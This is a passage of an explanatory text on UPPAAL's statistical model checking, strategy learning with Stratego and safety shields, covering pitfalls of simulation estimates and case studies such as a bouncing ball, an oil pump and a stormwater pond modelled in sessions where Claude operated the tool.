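In the matched version, which gives the fairest comparison, UPPAAL was still about 22 times faster on the larger estimate. But UPPAAL's developers ran the comparison and used only one family of models.

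### Parallel runs can reverse a verdict

Random runs are independent, so they can be divided among many processors, but this can bias a sequential test because short runs finish first and are counted first. Bulychev and colleagues describe an experiment with a model that succeeds after 100 time units with probability 0.58 and otherwise fails after 1 time unit. A test of whether the probability of success is at least 0.5 should therefore return yes.

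Suppose 20 cores start at once and report each result as it arrives. A run that fails ends almost immediately, and its core starts another, while a run that succeeds takes 100 time units. On average, the 20 cores report about 14 failures before the first success. With more cores, more failures arrive first, and the test may stop before enough successes arrive to balance them. The researchers modelled this naive procedure in UPPAAL SMC and found that its chance of reaching the right answer fell towards zero as they added cores.

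UPPAAL avoids the bias by collecting results in batches of equal size and counting the same number from every core. An estimate with a fixed number of runs doesn't have this bias, because the program waits for every run to finish. On a FireWire model, such an estimate took 621.7 seconds on one core and 8.5 seconds on 128.

### Rare events

Simulation can show that a bad state is reachable, barring numerical errors, but it can't prove that one is unreachable. If an event occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs, a sample of 738 runs has a 93% chance of missing it. In *Statistical Model Checking in Uppaal*, David, Larsen and colleagues say that it may take billions of runs to have good confidence that a state is unreachable rather than just rare.

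Some possible events have probability zero. Suppose a guard requires `x == 3` and the invariant lets the automaton wait until `x` is 4. A random delay will almost never end at exactly 3, so the simulator never takes the edge, although exhaustive search would explore it. If the invariant is `x ≤ 3` instead, the automaton cannot wait past 3 and takes the edge every time.

Estimates of averages can be wrong in the same way. UPPAAL can also estimate the expected maximum or minimum of a quantity, such as the longest queue in a run, with a confidence interval based on Student's t-distribution. Budde and colleagues tested the very similar normal interval on a model in which an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 accounts for the whole average. Most samples of 500 runs did not include that outcome, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average only 39% of the time.

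### Delays that the modeller did not choose

Even a perfect estimate holds only for a particular set of delay distributions, which UPPAAL may have supplied by default. In *A review of statistical model checking pitfalls on real-time stochastic models*, Bohlender, Bruintjes and colleagues (2014) ran small examples in UPPAAL SMC and Modes at 99% confidence with a margin of ±0.01. The two tools' estimates often differed by far more than that margin.

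In one example, an automaton can wait up to 5 time units. It can take one edge between times 0 and 1, and another between times 4 and 5. Although the two windows are equally long, UPPAAL estimated the probability of taking the first edge at 0.19 to 0.21. It draws a random delay between 0 and 5, and any delay longer than 1 leaves only the second edge. The tool modes estimated the same probability at 0.98 to 1.00, because Bohlender and colleagues had set it to act as soon as possible.

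UPPAAL and Modes can still give different estimates when a model states its distribution explicitly. In another example, the delay was exponential with rate 0.5, but the only edge was open between times 1 and 5. UPPAAL starts the delay at time 1, when the edge opens, and estimated the chance of taking the edge at 0.86 to 0.88. Modes starts the delay at time 0 and treats a delay shorter than 1 as a deadlock, and it estimated the chance at 0.51 to 0.53.

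Bohlender and colleagues don't regard these differences as bugs. Each tool has to fill gaps in the model, and either choice may suit a particular application. But a user may mistake a tool's default for a fact about the system. Modellers can program almost any distribution into UPPAAL, including the normal distribution. If they have measured the real delays, they can choose a distribution that fits them. Otherwise, they can at least try several and see whether the answer changes.

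### Checking simulation against exhaustive search

One of the UPPAAi sessions, in which Claude operated UPPAAL, used both methods on the same problem. It concerned network switches that open and close gates on a fixed timetable so that urgent messages find the line free. A *guard band* is a pause before each urgent slot during which no ordinary message may start, since a long one could run over into the slot. Dolog and colleagues report these results for a small network with a deadline of 48 time units:

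| Guard band | Worst delay | Estimated chance of a missed deadline in 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 52 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 49 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 48 | 0 |

With a guard band of 7, the deadline was missed in only 3 of 2,000 runs. At that rate, a sample of 36 runs, the number UPPAAL needed for train 5, would contain no missed deadline about 95% of the time. Exhaustive search found one in half a second. Only a guard band of 8 time units, the length of the longest ordinary message, prevented missed deadlines.

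Simulation also exposed an error in Claude's prediction for a schedule with inaccurate clocks. Claude predicted that 1 in 64 combinations of clock errors would cause a missed deadline, but the simulated estimate was 0.027 to 0.038, about twice that. Claude then had UPPAAL check the combinations exhaustively. The check revealed a second failing case, in which the switch's clock ran late, so the correct figure was 2 in 64, or 0.031.

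Three other simulation results conflicted with exhaustive verification or with Claude's predictions, each time because of an error in the version of the model that Claude had written for simulation. One edge never fired because it combined an exponential rate with a guard on a clock, and a choice was biased because it depended on a clock having an exact value. Simulation alone would have given precise-looking probabilities for the faulty model.

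## Learning a controller and keeping it safe

In earlier examples, such as the LEGO sorting machine, UPPAAL checked a controller that somebody had already designed. It can also compute a controller. The user models the system as a *timed game*, a timed automaton in which the controller chooses some transitions and the environment chooses the others. UPPAAL then looks for a *strategy*, a rule that specifies which actions the controller must or may take in each state. The Tiga engine finds strategies that are certain to keep the system safe or meet a deadline. Stratego, which David, Jensen and colleagues presented in *Uppaal Stratego*, uses machine learning to choose among the actions that Tiga permits, aiming to minimize a quantity such as time or energy.

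### A deadline and a cost

A small game from David, Jensen and colleagues, in *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!*, shows how the two fit together. A process must finish within 210 time units. Its first step costs nothing and takes between 0 and 100 time units, with every duration equally likely. The controller then has three options:

| Option | Remaining time | Cost per time unit | Expected cost |
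|---|---|---|---|
| Take `a` at once | 60 to 120 | 3 | 270 |
| Take `b` at once | 20 to 140 | 2 | 160 |
| Wait | 90 to 100 | 4 | 380 |

Option `b` has the lowest average cost, but it can take 140 time units, so it is safe only if the first step took at most 70. Option `a` is safe up to 90, and after that the controller has to wait. A controller that always takes the safe option with the lowest average cost uses `b` in 70% of runs, `a` in 20% and waits in 10%. Its expected cost is 0.7 × 160 + 0.2 × 270 + 0.1 × 380 = 204. Always waiting would also meet the deadline, but at a cost of 380. Always taking `b` would lower the expected cost to 160, but some runs would miss the deadline, taking up to 240 time units.

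Stratego reaches its answer in four steps:

1. It sets aside the costs and probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent that may choose any delay the model allows. Tiga solves this game and returns the *most permissive* strategy, which allows every action that still guarantees the deadline.
2. The SMC engine simulates the original model, with its probabilities, under that strategy. At first it chooses at random among the permitted actions.
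3. A learning algorithm uses these runs to favour cheaper actions. It can only choose among the actions that Tiga permits, so the guarantee survives.
4. SMC queries estimate the cost and other properties of the learned strategy.

In the example, choosing randomly among the permitted actions gave a cost of about 404, which is higher than the cost of always waiting. Three learning methods reduced the cost to between 203.7 and 206.3. The lowest figure is slightly below the true minimum because it is an estimate from 2,000 runs.

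David and colleagues consider games that have a clock for total time and don't allow infinitely many actions in a finite time. They state that if any strategy is certain to meet the deadline in such a game, there is a single most permissive one, which depends only on the current state. Tiga computes this strategy exactly, using zones. No such method exists for costs, because it is undecidable in general whether a controller can always keep the total cost of a timed game below a limit. This is one reason to learn from simulations instead.

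Users can reuse a strategy in later queries by adding `under` and its name. In David and colleagues' example for Stratego, four people share the sections of a newspaper, and Kim has to finish within an hour to catch a plane. Tiga found a strategy that guaranteed this, but an exhaustive check showed that Marius could not join him. The learner then improved Peter's chances within Kim's strategy, and simulation gave a probability of at least 0.9 that Jakob would also finish. In that version, exhaustive checks needed a strategy made of zones, so they worked only under strategies from Tiga, and learned strategies could only be tested by simulation.

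### Better learning methods

The methods of 2014 and 2015 learned from batches of runs. They kept the cheapest runs in each batch, recorded which actions the controller had taken at which clock values, and made those actions more likely in the next batch. If several rounds brought no improvement, they started again from random choice. The three methods differed in how they stored the preferences:

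- The covariance method stored the average clock values at which each action had worked well, and how those values varied together. It favoured the action whose record was closest to the current state.
- Logistic regression fitted a smooth curve that gave the probability of each action.
- The splitting method built a tree of questions such as "is `x` above 2?", with preferences at the ends of the branches.

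On three small scheduling problems, these methods found the same strategies as an exact algorithm, with decision boundaries within 0.5 time units of the best ones. They took less than 70 seconds each, while the exact algorithm took between 176 and 8,547 seconds. In one larger problem, though, the covariance method's expected cost rose from 2,213 without a guarantee to 2,765 when it had to respect the tightest deadline that Tiga could find.

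Keeping only the best-scoring runs has a drawback, because a run may score well by luck. In *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball* (2019), Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues blamed this selection for strategies that failed to improve, or got worse, with more training. They replaced the old methods with two that learn from every run, *Q-learning* and *M-learning*.

Q-learning divides the state space into regions and keeps an estimate, Q, of the remaining cost of taking each action in each region. After each step of a run, it updates the estimate for the action just taken:

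new Q = (1 − 1/F) × old Q + (1/F) × (cost of the step + lowest Q in the next region)

F counts the updates so far, up to a fixed maximum. In the experiments the maximum was 2, so an estimate of 50 followed by a sample of 40 becomes 45. M-learning estimates how often each action leads from one region to another and at what cost, and calculates Q from those estimates. Both methods start with a single region and split it where the estimated costs in its two parts appear to differ.

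Jaeger and colleagues tested the methods on a game in which each hit that keeps a ball bouncing has a cost. They trained each method 50 times on 10,000 runs. The median cost was 40 for Q-learning, 39 for M-learning and 160 for the best of the old methods. With three balls, the medians were 128, 250 and 9,283. But in a highway model with three cars, the old methods did best, with a median cost of 6 against 8 and 14, even though their results had worsened since the first 100 runs. Jaeger and colleagues did not prove that the new methods converge to the best strategy when the regions change during learning, so "near-optimal" describes the methods' performance in experiments.

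### Shields for continuous systems

Tiga works with ordinary clocks, but the height of a ball or the voltage in a circuit follows differential equations, which makes reachability undecidable in general. The Aalborg group therefore builds an approximate *shield*, a strategy that lists the actions allowed in each state so that the system never violates a safety property.

The method divides the state space into a grid of cells. For each cell and action, it works out which cells the system could be in when the controller next has a choice. It then removes the cells that violate the safety property, followed by any cell in which every action might lead to a removed cell, and repeats this until nothing changes. The cells that remain form the largest set S that satisfies

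S = S₀ ∩ { C : ∃a ∀C′ (C –a→ C′ ⇒ C′ ∈ S) }

S₀ is the set of cells that are currently safe, and C –a→ C′ means that action a can lead from some point in cell C to some point in cell C′. A cell is in S if it is currently safe and has at least one action that always leads to a cell in S. The shield permits every such action in each cell of S.

Suppose a toy car is heading for a wall and each cell is a pair of whole numbers, the distance to the wall and the speed. In each step the controller either brakes, which lowers the speed by 1, or coasts. The car then moves forward by its speed and crashes if the distance reaches 0.

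- At distance 1 and speed 2, the car crashes even if it brakes, so the first round removes this cell.
- At distance 3 and speed 3, coasting causes a crash and braking leads to the cell just removed, so the second round removes this one too.
- At distance 4 and speed 3, braking leads to distance 2 and speed 2, from which the car can still stop. Coasting leads to distance 1 and speed 3, where a crash is certain. The shield therefore permits only braking.

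If the transitions between cells are exact, a theorem guarantees that the shield is safe for the continuous model, not just for the grid. But the tool usually can't calculate them exactly, so it simulates each action from evenly spaced points in each cell and records where the runs end. If it misses a transition, the shield may permit an unsafe action.

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, found that this can happen. For a bouncing ball, on a grid of about 900,000 cells, a shield based on two sample points per dimension allowed an unsafe run. With four points per dimension, they found no unsafe run in a million. They also built a shield with JuliaReach, a program that calculates a set certain to contain every reachable state. This shield was safe by construction but took 41 hours to build, compared with 19 minutes for sampling on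 the same grid. The two shields were largely the same, though the one from JuliaReach was slightly more restrictive.

The grid itself is conservative, because a single dangerous point makes the whole cell count as dangerous. This can partly hide the effect of missed transitions. On a coarse grid for a voltage converter, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield with no observed failures. Sampling three or four points revealed more transitions, and the method then classified even the starting state as unsafe. A finer grid solved the problem.

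### Shielding before or after learning

A shield can restrict the learner during training, or it can correct any forbidden action that a finished controller picks. Brorholt and colleagues compared the two approaches in a cruise-control model, in which a car follows another as closely as possible without hitting it. The goal is to minimize the distance between the cars, added up over 120 seconds.

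With the shield in place during training, the cost was 6,912. When the shield was added after training and replaced unsafe actions with safe ones chosen at random, the cost was 11,371. Choosing the replacements to minimise cost reduced this only to 10,768. A controller trained without the shield may rely on actions that the shield later blocks, whereas one trained with it learns to make the best use of the actions it will have.

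They also tried training without a shield and instead adding a penalty of up to 1,000 for each safety violation. Larger penalties made violations rarer but did not rule them out.

### The bouncing ball

The Aalborg group built shield construction into UPPAAL itself, as Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) describe in *UPPAAL COSHY*. Their main example is again a bouncing ball. Every 0.1 seconds the player decides whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each bounce takes away a random part of the ball's speed. The safety property is that the ball never enters the location `Stop`, which it does if it becomes too slow. The cost `c` is the number of attempted hits, `p` is the ball's height and `v` is its velocity.

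| Purpose | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from cost alone | `strategy efficient = minE(c) [<=120] {} -> {v, p} : <> time>=120` | the player never hits |
| Estimate the hits | `E[<=120;100] (max: c) under efficient` | about 0 |
| Estimate the failures | `Pr[<=120;10000] (<> Ball.Stop) under efficient` | 0.9995 to 1 |
| Build a shield | `strategy shield = acontrol: A[] !Ball.Stop { v[-13, 13]:1300, p[0, 11]:550, Ball.location }` | 1,430,000 cells |
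| Learn under the shield | `strategy shielded_efficient = minE(c) [<=120] {} -> {v, p} : <> time>=120 under compact_shield` | the player hits when needed |
| Estimate the hits | `E[<=120;100] (max: c) under shielded_efficient` | 34.6 ± 0.6 |
| Estimate the failures | `Pr[<=120;10000] (<> Ball.Stop) under shielded_efficient` | 0 to 0.00053 |

The first strategy learned was never to hit the ball, because that minimized the penalty for hits. The ball stopped in all 10,000 test runs. With the shield, the player hit the ball about 35 times in 120 seconds, and it never stopped in 10,000 runs.

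The upper limit of 0.00053 follows from those 10,000 clean runs. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. A two-sided interval with 99% confidence leaves 0.5% on each side, so the limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.005:

p = 1 − 0.005^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.00053

The limit applies to 120-second runs. An hour contains 30 such periods, so if each carried a risk of 0.00053, the risk for the hour would be about 1.6%.

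The grid has 1,300 divisions for velocity, 550 for height and two for the ball's location, which gives 1,430,000 cells. That is a lot to store on a small controller. Neighbouring cells often permit the same actions, so a compression algorithm merges them into larger rectangles and stores the result as a decision tree. The algorithm reduced this shield to 2,972 regions in 53 seconds without changing which actions the shield permits. The `compact_shield` in the table is this compressed version.

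The evidence that the shield is safe is statistical, unlike Tiga's guarantee for timed games. In Brorholt and colleagues' benchmark, the tool simulated each action once from each of nine points in a cell, so it could easily miss an unusually large loss of speed at a bounce. Safety also depends on the user's settings, which in this example count the ball as safe if it leaves the grid by going too high or too fast. The user can also leave variables out of the grid to save time, but leaving out one that affects safety can make the shield unsound. The 10,000 clean runs were simulations of the model, not tests on a real ball.

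### An industrial oil pump

The 2023 study also included a control problem from industry. A pump supplies oil to a tank, and a machine draws oil from it in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds, with random variations. The controller must keep the volume between a minimum and a maximum, and should preferably keep it low to reduce wear. Once it switches the pump off, the pump has to stay off for two seconds.

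The method found no safe strategy from the starting state when the grid had 280,000 cells. With 1.1 million cells it built a shield, which took 32 minutes with two sample points per dimension and over five hours with four. Brorholt and colleagues then tested the shield with a controller that chose at random among the permitted actions, because a trained controller might avoid danger by itself and so test the shield less severely. They found no violation in a million runs, so the probability of a safe run is at least 99.9995%, with 99% confidence.

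All of this took place in simulation. David and colleagues also mention earlier hydraulic pump controllers, made with Tiga, that improved energy consumption by 60% over industrial practice at the time. They don't say whether anyone measured this on real pumps.

### A storm-water pond

A learned strategy can also reveal a fault in the system it controls. In one of the 2026 UPPAAi sessions, a user asked Claude to model a stormwater pond and produce a controller that would keep the water between 1.0 and 2.5 metres deep, prevent overflow, and keep the average level as high as possible. Every 30 minutes, the controller could set the outlet to closed, one third open, two thirds open or fully open. It had no shield, and the learner minimised a penalty that was much larger for overflow than for low water.

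The first learned strategy kept the pond close to the minimum level. The reason was that extreme rain brought in 180 cubic metres a minute, while the fully open outlet released only 60, so no strategy could always prevent an overflow. Claude doubled the outlet's capacity and trained the controller again. Dolog and colleagues report these estimates for 24 hours of simulated weather:

| Outlet capacity (m³/min) | Control | Average level | Chance of overflow | Chance of falling below 1.0 m |
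|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | random | 0.47 m | 6.4 ± 4.0% | not checked |
| 60 | learned | 1.08 m | 3.6 ± 3.4% | 94% |
| 120 | random | 0.22 m | at most 5% | not checked |
| 120 | learned | 1.32 m | 5.5 ± 3.9% | 58% |

With the larger outlet, the learned controller kept more water in the pond, and overflows became about five times less severe. The margins of error overlap, so the estimates don't show that overflows became rarer. The pond overflowed about as rarely under random control as under learned control, but only because random control left it nearly empty. A user looking only at the overflow figures would have no reason to prefer the learned controller.

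Learning the strategy took about seven minutes, and less training made overflows 28 times more severe. Claude instead used a coarser time step when simulating the water level, which cut the learning time to under two minutes without making the strategy worse.

The pond, its outlet and the weather existed only in the model. As a stress test, Claude chose rainfall of 34 to 108 millimetres a day, compared with a Danish average of about 2.
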